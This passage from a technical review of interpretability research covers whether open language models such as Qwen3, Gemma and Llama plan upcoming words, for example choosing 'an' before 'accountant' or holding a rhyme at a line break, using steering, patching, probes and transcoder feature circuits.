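The probe scores also do not consistently rise with planning ability across the Qwen3 models. The 8B and 32B models scored close to 0.6, but the 14B model, which does best of the five on the tasks below, scored under 0.5.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In each of three tasks, the model has to write a small grammatical word whose form depends on the word after it.

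| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word | Number of examples | Smallest model that reliably gets the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 | 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 | 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es ("the sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 | None |

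The a/an prompts describe professions and everyday objects, and each starts with one completed example to show the task. Of the 458 answers, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time without planning. To avoid rewarding this, Hanna and Ameisen report recall separately for each article, which is the share of prompts needing that article where the model writes it.

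Every model had recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models had zero recall because they always wrote "a". Recall then rose smoothly through the 4B and 8B models, and only the 14B model passed 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues had asked whether planning appears abruptly with scale, and on this task it doesn't.

The small models might have failed because they lacked the word for someone who handles financial records. To check, the researchers supplied the article and let each model write the noun. With the correct article, models larger than 4B gave the expected noun more than 80 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones did moderately well. With the wrong article, even the best models gave it only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, which still suggests that some of them keep the planned noun when it doesn't fit the article.

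The is/are task more clearly separates computing a number from choosing a verb that agrees with it. Given the correct verb, every model wrote the correct number. Given the wrong verb, the small models still wrote the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They can subtract 4 from 5, but the result doesn't affect their choice of verb. The 14B and 32B models instead often wrote an incorrect number that fit the verb.

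This check shows that a small model can work out the answer, but it doesn't show when. A model that works out "accountant" only when it has to write the noun is one token too late to choose the article. Counts of planning features, the features for the upcoming noun, suggest that this is what happens. On prompts that need "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models have very few such features active at "is". The 4B and 8B models have many when they go on to choose "an" and far fewer when they wrongly choose "a". The 14B model has many in both cases, so its remaining mistakes probably have another cause.

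### From the planned word to the article

Hanna and Ameisen traced a feature circuit for each example to find out how the noun influences the article. In the 14B model, the phrase "handles financial records" activates features for accountants and accounting at the word "is". These activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, and features that promote "a" and "an" as articles. Together they raise the score of "an". The accounting features appear to be the ones the model ordinarily uses for that concept, as with the rabbit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

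To find planning features automatically, they selected features that are active at the last word of the prompt and either promote the planned word (or the beginning of it) or have that word in at least 5 of the 10 texts that activate them most. This method found much the same features as a manual search.

They set the planning features to zero when a model had chosen the correct article and multiplied them by 5 when it had chosen the wrong one. When the correct article was "an", zeroing lowered its probability and multiplying raised it sharply. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a". The 4B and 8B models also responded, so they seem to have the mechanism even though they use it less reliably.

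The lack of effect on "a" makes sense if "a" is the default. A model can write "a biologist" correctly without representing "biologist" in advance, so only "an" gives good evidence of planning.

Splitting the examples this way also slightly favours the hypothesis, because almost any disturbance could make a correct answer worse and a wrong one better. As a control, the researchers changed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these features occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them didn't help.

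A more interesting objection is that the accountant features might point in a direction that overlaps with the model's vocabulary vector for "an". If something else in the model raised the scores of both articles, that overlap would be enough to pick the right one, without an intermediate step that selects the article based on the noun.

To see how one can test this, let $m$ be the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", and let $z$ be the activity of an accountant feature. In a simplified linear circuit, the feature's contribution to $m$ is

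$$\Delta m = \underbrace{z\,u}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{z\,v\,w}_{\text{indirect}},$$

where $u$ is how strongly the feature pushes $m$ by itself, $v$ is how strongly it activates an article feature, and $w$ is how strongly that article feature pushes $m$. With invented values of $z = 2$, $u = 0.1$, $v = 0.5$ and $w = 0.8$, the direct part is 0.2 and the indirect part is 0.8. If $m$ starts at 0.6, zeroing the accountant feature brings it down to −0.4, and the model writes "a". If the researcher freezes all the other features first, $m$ only drops to 0.4, and the model still writes "an".

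Hanna and Ameisen ran this frozen version on all five models. Zeroing did much less harm in this version, and multiplying lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. The direct route therefore can't account for most of the effect.

They found further support by multiplying the same planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often went on to write the planned word, but much less often put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is good evidence of forward planning, which the other interventions don't measure because they only test the effect on the article. It also shows that the backward planning is narrow, because the noun's features help select an article when the sentence already calls for one but do little to build a phrase around the noun elsewhere.

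One could still object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single word that spans several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is hardly a fixed unit. I find that a fair reply, though in both tasks the models plan only one word beyond the next.

The interventions also depend on the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and describe the one for Qwen3 4B as weak. They also trained pairs of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. Most features that appeared in both transcoders of a pair were close copies of single neurons, and the other features varied much more between runs. A retrained Qwen3 transcoder might therefore divide "accountant" among features differently, which could change the counts of planning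 features. It would not change the recall of "an", which is measured directly from the models' output and is the study's strongest evidence that model size matters.

### Verbs, genders and measure words

The is/are results resemble the a/an results, except that the ability appears in smaller models. Every model handled "are". For "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models from 8B up were perfect. Zeroing and multiplying planning features again worked only on the rarer form, and freezing the other features again weakened the effect.

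The circuits often contain a feature for the number 1, sometimes features for 2 and 3, and rarely any for larger numbers. The models may not have features for larger numbers, or the transcoders may have missed them. The feature for 1 also matters most for the rarer verb form, "is", which is correct only when one animal remains.

Results on the Spanish task were much weaker. Recall for the feminine article "la" rose with model size but never passed 0.6, and the interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. The active ones often fired on the English word, so the circuit for "pulpo" might contain a feature for "octopus". English nouns have no grammatical gender, so such a feature can't determine the choice between "el" and "la" unless the model also connects it to the gender of the Spanish noun. Hanna and Ameisen suspect the cause is the models' limited ability outside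 English and Chinese.

They therefore also tried Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "four head of cattle". The right measure word depends on the noun that follows. In ten sentences, they suppressed the features of the planned noun and turned up those of a noun from another sentence. The models switched to the expected measure word in 20 per cent of cases at the small end of the family and 52 per cent at the large end. About half of this effect remained when they froze the other features. This may be because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a noun's features could promote them directly. With only ten sentences, the results are at most weak evidence that the effect grows with model size.

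So the size at which planning appears depends on the task, even within one family, and on training. Qwen3 models without instruction tuning were slightly better at a/an than the tuned versions, with a higher recall of "an" from 1.7B upwards. They were much worse at is/are and never learned to choose "is" reliably, although they got the number right. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the a/an sentences resemble ordinary training text, whereas is/are involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

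### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen used couplets to test whether this ability extends to a whole line. To avoid poems that the models had memorised, they had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as first love and urban life. Each model then wrote a second line, always taking its most likely next token. They looked up the last words of both lines in a pronouncing dictionary to see whether their vowels and final consonants matched.

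Larger models rhymed more often, and the 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When a matching vowel also counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page", its rate was about 80 per cent. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 8B model ended its line on "undo", which shares only its vowel with "root", and the 0.6B model ended on "sing".

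The researchers traced circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model, working back from the rhyming word. One couplet by the 14B model starts with "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and ends with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the circuit works as follows:

1. At the end of the first line, features for its final sound become active. Qwen3 usually represents the vowel and the final consonant separately, so "-ayed" involves at least two features. Other features there mark the end of a line of poetry.
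2. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan.
3. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active. They make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features attract them.
4. The heads bring the sound over, similar rhyme features become active in the second line, and they stay active until the model writes a word that fits.
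5. End-of-line features then make the model stop.

This resembles the improvising strategy that Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to use, in which the model chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. In Haiku's carrot couplet, however, candidate words such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

Feature circuits don't explain attention, so the third step needed separate tests. Setting the features for an approaching line end to 5 times their usual activity made the models rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The circuits cover only successful couplets, so the rhyming rate started at 100 per cent. Setting the same features to −5 times their usual activity cut it to below 20 per cent in every model above 0.6B. Doing this to the end-of-line features on the first line reduced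 rhyming equally, and the text stayed fluent in both cases.

They also found the five attention heads whose attention to the first line dropped most when they suppressed the features for an approaching line end. Redirecting only those heads' attention to the start of the text reduced rhyming substantially, though by 20 to 30 points less than suppressing the features did. Nobody has published such a test of attention for Haiku's couplet.

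### Steering towards another rhyme

The rhyme features at the end of the first line are the most likely place for a plan. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen set the original rhyme features to −3 times their activity, added the rhyme features of another couplet at 7 times their activity, and let the model write the second line.

With steering, the 8B and 14B models ended on the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, or up to 60 per cent if a matching vowel counted. Their ordinary rhyming rates were higher, but only about 60 and 80 per cent at best, so the steering worked fairly well. This is forward planning by the definition in the last section, because a representation on the first line determines a word several tokens later.

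For backward planning, the earlier words of the line would also have to lead up to the new rhyme. Suppose that steering from "-ayed" to "-ight" produced "Hope flickers in the dead of night" (an invented line). "Hope flickers in the dead of" makes "night" easy to guess, while the original line's "Hope flickers where the shadows" doesn't. So the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, steered the model towards the new rhyme again, and counted how often it completed each line with that rhyme. If steering had made the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the steered lines should have done better, but they did no better than the originals.

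Without steering, the models completed the steered lines with the *original* rhyme almost 60 per cent of the time, so those lines did little to rule it out. They completed the original lines with that rhyme nearly 100 per cent of the time, but this figure means little because the researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed, and a model that always picks its most likely word will finish its own line the same way each time.

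Steering changed the wording before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines sampled with some randomness did. On average, however, the new words didn't suit the new rhyme any better. The results for these two models leaned slightly towards backward planning, and the researchers describe their negative finding as a lack of strong backward planning.

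Two aspects of the test may have made planning harder to detect. The rule for finding rhyme features misses a fair number of them, so the steering was probably incomplete. The steering also injected a sound, whereas the Haiku experiments injected particular words. Many words end in "-ight", so a model can prepare a line for a sound much less specifically than for a word like "rabbit".

The contrast with Haiku is less clear than it looks because the Qwen3 result is an average over many couplets, while the evidence that Haiku adapts its wording comes from one couplet studied in detail and a few published lines. Haiku may well plan more than Qwen3 14B, but no one has run the same test on it.

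### Features for one particular word

A minority of the 14B model's couplet circuits contain features for a specific upcoming word. In the circuit for a couplet that ends with "in the night", a feature promoting "night" is active before the model writes the phrase. Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features and suggest that the model might use them to plan short phrases, though not whole lines.

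The researchers tested the "say X" features in prose, which did not have to rhyme. For each model, they took the ten words with the most "say X" features and set those features to 3, 5 or 7 times their usual activity while the model continued fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from children's stories. They then checked whether the continuation contained the word, whether it was coherent up to the word, and whether the preceding wording had changed to accommodate it. Claude judged coherence, agreeing with human ratings 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers judged the wording on up to 100 examples per model.

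In one story, a girl on a walk sees a cat and starts to follow it. With the "night" features turned up, the model wrote that she saw a cat "in the night". Turning up the "dream" features often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models produced the target word more often and adapted the wording more often, but their outputs were no more coherent. Even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10 per cent of the outputs met all three conditions, and steering too strongly made the models write the word where it didn't belong.

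"In the night" and "American dream" are stock phrases, so the features may promote familiar word sequences that end in X. Hanna and Ameisen think this is the likely mechanism and may be an early form of planning, though they are quite uncertain. The objection about long words that span several tokens is stronger here than for "there is 1 dog left", because a model could store "in the night" as a unit.

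They conclude from all these tasks that forward and backward planning both improve with size, that forward planning improves first, and that planning several tokens ahead is still rare at 14B. The evidence that forward planning improves first comes mainly from the couplets, where the 8B and 14B models could change the rhyme but not fit the line to it. A model may use different circuits to plan for "an" and for a rhyme, and may manage only the first, so they don't think a single general planning mechanism is developing. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence of whether a model of the same size will plan on another.

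## Where open models up to 70 billion parameters hold the rhyme

A model writing a rhyming couplet can hold the rhyme sound, for example, at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. The line break has no sound of its own, so attention must have moved any rhyme information there. Claude 3.5 Haiku held its plan for "rabbit" at the line break. The Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied mostly retrieved the sound from the end of the first line when they were near the end of the second.

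The position matters because even a model that improvises depends on the first line's last word. Two studies from 2026 tested both positions in open models and reached conclusions that seem incompatible. *What's the plan?* calls planning a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters up. Ma and Rui found that only one of fourteen models, Gemma 3 27B, uses a plan at the line break.

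### Steering 23 models at one token

*What's the plan?* covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, in both base and instruction-tuned versions where possible. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, groups of words with the same ending sound, such as "-ing" or "-ight". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of these to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

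To switch a model from one rhyme family to another, they computed the difference between its average activity on lines from each family, at one layer and position, and multiplied it by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line without further intervention. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and position where steering worked best.

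After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they ordinarily rhymed. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the weakest at rhyming.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but this is weak evidence of planning. If the first line were edited to end in "night" instead of "wing", a model that improvised its rhyme would also end the next line in "-ight", because it would attend to that sound. Steering may have the same effect by changing the model's activations instead of the text. A change in the words leading up to the rhyme would be better evidence.

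When the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, its most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all". Across the whole second line, they found more of these changes in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The position of the first change depended much less on model size.

### Rewriting the last word

The main test for backward planning had the model write the last word of its line again. The researchers removed the first line, leaving a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every", so the model had no line to rhyme with. They then compared how often the model chose words from the original rhyme family, such as "trick", with how often it chose words from the other families.

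Every model beat this baseline, including those with 1 billion parameters. Lines written under steering also led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to theirs. This helps to rule out the first line's topic as the explanation. A first line about darkness might lead to a second line that suits "night" without any plan, but the steered lines followed first lines written for a different rhyme.

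A model without a plan could pass this test if it tends to end a line wherever a rhyme happens to fit. Suppose "-ight" words have a 40 per cent chance at half of the places where a line could end, and a 2 per cent chance at the other half. The model would usually continue past the places where a rhyme is unlikely and stop at one where it is more likely. The rewritten word would then rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, even though the model hadn't chosen any earlier words to prepare for it. Steering also changed the middle of the line, which is evidence against this explanation, but the test alone doesn't exclude it.

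Qwen3 models passed this test, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found no strong backward planning in the same family. Their test kept the first line and the steering in place. A model that can still use the rhyme sound may force a rhyme into almost any line, which would hide a small advantage of the steered wording. Without the first line and the steering, only the wording can lead the model to the rhyme. The two results are therefore compatible if Qwen3's earlier words favour the rhyme only slightly.

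### The line break in two Gemma models

Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. It was slightly less effective than steering at the last word, but the lines it produced scored about as well on the planning tests.

The researchers traced the effect in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31. In four couplets, they picked a point in the second line where steering changed the model's preferred next word. They then ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they have under steering. Let $M$ be the logit of the steered continuation's first token minus that of the ordinary one. For a first line ending in "brick", $M$ was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it and 4.61 with only the two heads changed, so the heads recovered

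$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

of the effect. The other couplets gave 59, 66 and 93 per cent. In the couplet with 66 per cent, $M$ rose from −4.94 to −1.07, so the model still preferred its original continuation.

Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they make a significant difference only at some words, usually near the end of the line. Feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then turn the sound into predictions of particular words. This is good evidence of backward planning in Gemma 2 9B, because the heads change a word that comes before the rhyme. The planning is over a short distance, as in Qwen3.

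Gemma 3 27B can apparently use either the last word or the line break. When the researchers blocked attention to both, it could no longer do the task well. When they blocked only one, it still planned well, although its lines led up to the rhyme best when nothing was blocked.

### The "-ight" features in Gemma and Llama

The public layer-20 feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B shows a similar contrast. Feature 5,862 fires on words that rhyme with "night". It also fires on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the rhyme is already complete. The pattern held across a sample of 100 couplets.

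Feature 63,080 in layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, which represents the same sound, also fires on the rhyming words. But at the following line break, it is no more active than on words with a different rhyme. This fits the finding that steering at the line break fails in Llama.

The comparison uses one feature from each model, and the models' dictionaries differ in size. Gemma's has about 16,000 features, and Llama's must have more than 63,000, judging by its feature's number. A wider dictionary could have split off a separate feature for "-ight at a line break". The steering results don't depend on any dictionary, so they are the stronger evidence that the models differ.

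In Gemma 2 9B, the "-ight" feature also influences what the model writes. The researchers gave the model a first line ending in "weep" and, at the line break, added the direction of the "-ight" feature and subtracted that of an "-eep" feature. The model ended the second line on "-ight" in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

These plans seem to specify a sound more than a word. When the researchers steered the ending towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge with size and might work better in a larger model like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their experiment used a single first line, so it is only weak evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which introduces a tool that translates a model's activity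 into readable text, reports that Opus 4.6, a larger Claude model, plans to end the carrot couplet on "rabbit".

### Information at the line break that most models don't use

Ma and Rui compared the information probes can read at the line break with the information the models use. They call a position "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the rhyming word from it much better than from other positions. Their stricter label, "causally active planning site", requires evidence from patching.

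Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for training the probes. Each second line was cut off, and the model under study wrote its own. The probe predicted the last word of that line from the model's activity at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. A probe looking eight tokens ahead did far better in couplets than in ordinary prose, where it did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore carry information about the coming word specifically when they have to rhyme.

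To compare model sizes, the researchers took the accuracy of the probe at the line break and subtracted that of the probe at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest difference at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B and clearly positive in the largest model of each family. Picking the best layer slightly favours large models, because they have more layers and so more chances of showing a large difference by chance.

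For the patching test, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Each prompt also included the first three words of the second line, here "and hoped that". They replaced the model's activity at one position with its activity on the other prompt and had the model finish the line 20 times. Patching the last word could make the "fright" couplet end "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched every layer at once.

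| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0% |
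| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The clearest evidence against relying on probes comes from the line break in Llama 3.1 70B, where a probe can predict the upcoming rhyme from the model's activity, but replacing that activity almost never changes the rhyme. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several reasons why a probe can find options that a model doesn't take. The model may have worked out the consequences of those options, the activity may encode facts about the situation, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer. Several of these can be true at once.

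The patching test measures forward planning, because each prompt fixes the opening of the second line and the score counts only its ending. It doesn't measure whether the words in between suit the new rhyme.

Each percentage is also based on only five pairs of prompts, which together produced 100 completions. In Gemma 3 27B, patching only the best layer switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across the pairs. If a model used the line break in 30 per cent of couplets, five randomly chosen pairs would include none of those couplets about one time in six. For the largest model in each family, Ma and Rui therefore repeated the test with steering vectors built from 100 lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break worked in 85 to 95 per cent of cases in Gemma 3 27B and hardly at all in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

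### Five heads that move the sound

Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time shows where the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. This reverses around layer 30, and patching the line break has its greatest effect at layer 33. Ma and Rui call the change a handoff. After it, overwriting the last word has little effect because later positions get the sound mainly from the line break.

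To find which attention heads carry the rhyme sound from the last word to the line break, the researchers ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to that word. Three heads direct at least 95 per cent of their attention there. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five together, all in layers 28 and 30, switched the rhyme in 46 per cent of cases.

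That patch replaces everything the heads write at the line break, including anything they picked up from other words. A more careful version isolates the route from the last word:

1. They ran the original prompt but replaced the activity at the last word with that from the other prompt, and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original prompt again, unchanged except that they inserted those recorded outputs at the line break.

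This switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads never switched it, and neither did feed-forward blocks. The 90 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from five prompt pairs. Adding more heads made the effect smaller.

The five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B carry information about the rhyme sound to the line break, while the two in Gemma 2 9B carry it from the end of the first line to the words being written. Nobody has yet traced both steps in one model, so it isn't known whether the two models use the same mechanism.

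### Why parameter count doesn't set the threshold

Gemma 2 9B keeps the rhyme at the line break, but Gemma 3 12B doesn't, and neither does Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B. These results suggest that size alone doesn't decide where a model keeps the rhyme. The evidence comes from steering for Gemma 2 9B and from patching for Gemma 3 12B, but the two methods agree on Gemma 3 27B and Llama, so the difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

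Within the Gemma 3 family, the jump from 0 per cent at 12B to 67 per cent at 27B looks like a threshold. But one model above it, in one family, isn't enough to establish where the threshold lies or whether size causes it. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training sets Gemma 3 27B apart.

The tokenizer is a possible cause. Qwen and Llama treat a comma followed by a line break as one token. Gemma splits it into two, so the line break has its own token, which might make it easier to store the rhyme there. But in their study, the 1B, 4B and 12B models of Gemma 3 split the text the same way and don't store the rhyme at the line break, so the tokenizer can't be enough on its own.

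Size alone doesn't determine how well a model rhymes either. In *What's the plan?*, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly more often than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B. Gemma's larger vocabulary may help, since it has single tokens for about 70 per cent of the rhyming words in the study, compared with 51 per cent for Qwen3 and Llama 3. This difference doesn't affect comparisons within a family, where larger models generally rhymed better.

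*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) later tried to repeat the Claude experiment on small models and found no sign that they choose the rhyme at the line break. It used open cross-layer transcoders, the kind of tool Anthropic applied to Haiku, and tested 444 rhyme pairs with 8,640 generated lines. Adding the direction for a new word at the line break almost always changed the next token, but the effect was gone six words later, where the rhyme was due. Adding the same directions just before the model wrote the rhyme did change it. The researchers conclude that these models choose the rhyme at the last moment and that the boundary between late and early choice lies somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their result agrees with the table above, but the results for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B make a single boundary in parameters unlikely.

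They also acknowledge that a small model might hold a plan in a spread-out form that their transcoders don't capture. Plans may be easiest to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of early commitment in small models, searched for similar groups of features in code and cooking and found none that would let researchers locate a plan. It attributes the difference to poetry being common enough on the web for models to develop features for rhyme groups. Failing to find a planning site in another kind of text therefore doesn't show that the model isn't planning there.

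### Do small models plan?

Whether a 1B model plans depends largely on how planning is defined. Ma and Rui report that patching the last word works broadly in every family from about 3 billion parameters upwards. Similarly, *What's the plan?* finds that steering at the last word works in all its models. Read literally, Ma and Rui's definition also makes the last word a causally active planning site, although they reserve the idea of a newly formed site for the line break.

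*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a stricter test for planning to Gemma 2 2B, using the carrot couplet. The model ended its line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." At each word, the researchers looked for earlier features that promote "habit" and suppressed them. A feature counted as planning only if suppressing it changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed "habit" from the line. No feature met all three conditions. The features that promoted "habit" responded to sounds such as "et" and to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and mattered only at the last step.

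This test can find a plan for a particular word but would probably miss a plan for a sound. A feature for words ending in "-it" might not have "habit" among the words it promotes most, and the light/night experiment suggests that even Gemma 2 9B mainly prepares a sound. So Gemma 2 2B could fail this test and still write lines that slightly favour the rhyme.

On programming tasks, the same 2B model sometimes passed the test. Asked to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it had to write a comma and then a sorting rule containing the number 1. When the researchers suppressed a feature promoting "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. On other tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring tokens of the same program, it improvised. The base version also planned, but less successfully, so instruction tuning seems to refine this ability rather than create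 it.

Studies that use questions with a noun as the answer also apply different standards. In *What's the plan?*, steering models from an answer such as "an eye" towards "a heart" shifted their choice of article in the expected direction in all 23 models, but Hanna and Ameisen found that only Qwen3 14B reliably wrote "an" when it should. A shift in frequency is a much easier standard to meet than reliable use. The questions in *What's the plan?* were also easier, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models could answer.

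The steering vector could also change the article directly, because it includes anything that goes along with the noun, such as a tendency to write "a". Hanna and Ameisen tested for this direct effect by freezing the models' other features.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B addresses part of this worry. The question was how many keys remain after 4 of 7 are lost. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers put "is" into the text instead, the model never wrote "1". The steering vector therefore carried the number as well as the verb, though this doesn't prove that the model uses the number to choose the verb. Across the full set of test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9 per cent of cases.

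| Study | Where it looks | What it requires | Result in small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | Last word and line break, whichever works better | Steering changes the rhyme, and the second line alone favours it | Planning from 1B, but weaker |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does | No strong backward planning, even at 14B |
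| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break separately | A patch changes the rhyme | Last word from about 3B; line break only in Gemma 3 27B |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Any earlier token | Suppressing a feature for the exact word changes the words before it and removes it | Gemma 2 2B improvises the couplet but sometimes plans in code |
| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Line break | Directions for a new word change the rhyme | No plan at the line break |

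Rhyming can fairly be called "universal" only in a weak sense, since nearly every model keeps the rhyme sound where later tokens can use it and rhymes more often than chance. Stronger abilities, such as rhyming reliably or choosing "an" for an upcoming noun, can fairly be said to "emerge with scale". Neither phrase fits the line-break plan well, because that plan appears in two Gemma models of quite different sizes but not in larger models from other families.

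### An earlier measure of looking ahead

Before anyone had found a model planning a rhyme, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for why a model's activity at one token is useful for later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful at a later token. In breadcrumbs, the features that help with the present prediction also happen to help with later ones.

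Training can reward pre-caching because the loss at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j>i$ train the model to compute things at position $i$ that help later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without these terms. A myopic model can still read earlier activations through attention, but training never adjusts those activations to help predict later tokens. The myopia gap is how much worse a myopic model does than an ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

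The first test of the method used an artificial task that a small model can solve well only by preparing in advance. In the hardest version, the answer at each position was a sum of sine functions of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer model can calculate each sine when the number arrives and add them up later, but it struggles to calculate ten at once. The ordinary model's loss was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, the same as for always answering zero.

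On ordinary English, pre-caching mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model thus kept $(5.33-3.40)/(5.33-3.28)\approx 94$ per cent of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation at this size.

The researchers then compared Pythia models, an open family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that pre-caching grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. They didn't have enough text to train the larger models fully from scratch, so they started all the models from their released parameters. Myopic training therefore had to undo behavior the models had already learned, and the gap may partly reflect how well it did so.

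Pre-caching is broader than planning, because a model could prepare a fact, a grammatical number or a sound for later without having chosen a particular word. *ParaScopes* (2025) found this kind of limited preparation in Llama 3.2 3B. Its decoders used the model's activity just before a new paragraph to recover information comparable to looking 5 to 10 tokens ahead, often including the topic. The paper found only weak signs of a plan for longer stretches of text.

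The rhyme sound at the line break could also be either pre-caching or breadcrumbs. In Llama 3.1 70B, it may be a by-product of ordinary attention that no later computation uses. In Gemma 3 27B, it controls a word several tokens later, and five attention heads move the sound there even though the first word of the next line seldom depends on it. That looks more like pre-caching, but nobody has trained a myopic model of this size to test whether the heads would still form.

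## Whether small and large models learn the same features and circuits

Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Claude's internals, so safety researchers often study a small open model and hope that the results carry over. They carry over only if the larger model has the same features and circuits and uses them in the same way. There is decent evidence that models of different sizes represent many of the same things, but much less evidence that they use them in the same way.

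### Matching features by what makes them fire

Researchers can't compare two feature dictionaries number by number, because each dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order and the two models' vectors usually have different lengths. Instead, they run both models on the same text and look for features that fire on the same tokens. In *Towards Universality* (2024), researchers did this with Pythia and Mamba, a model design that works without attention. They recorded every feature on a million tokens and gave each Pythia feature $i$ the score

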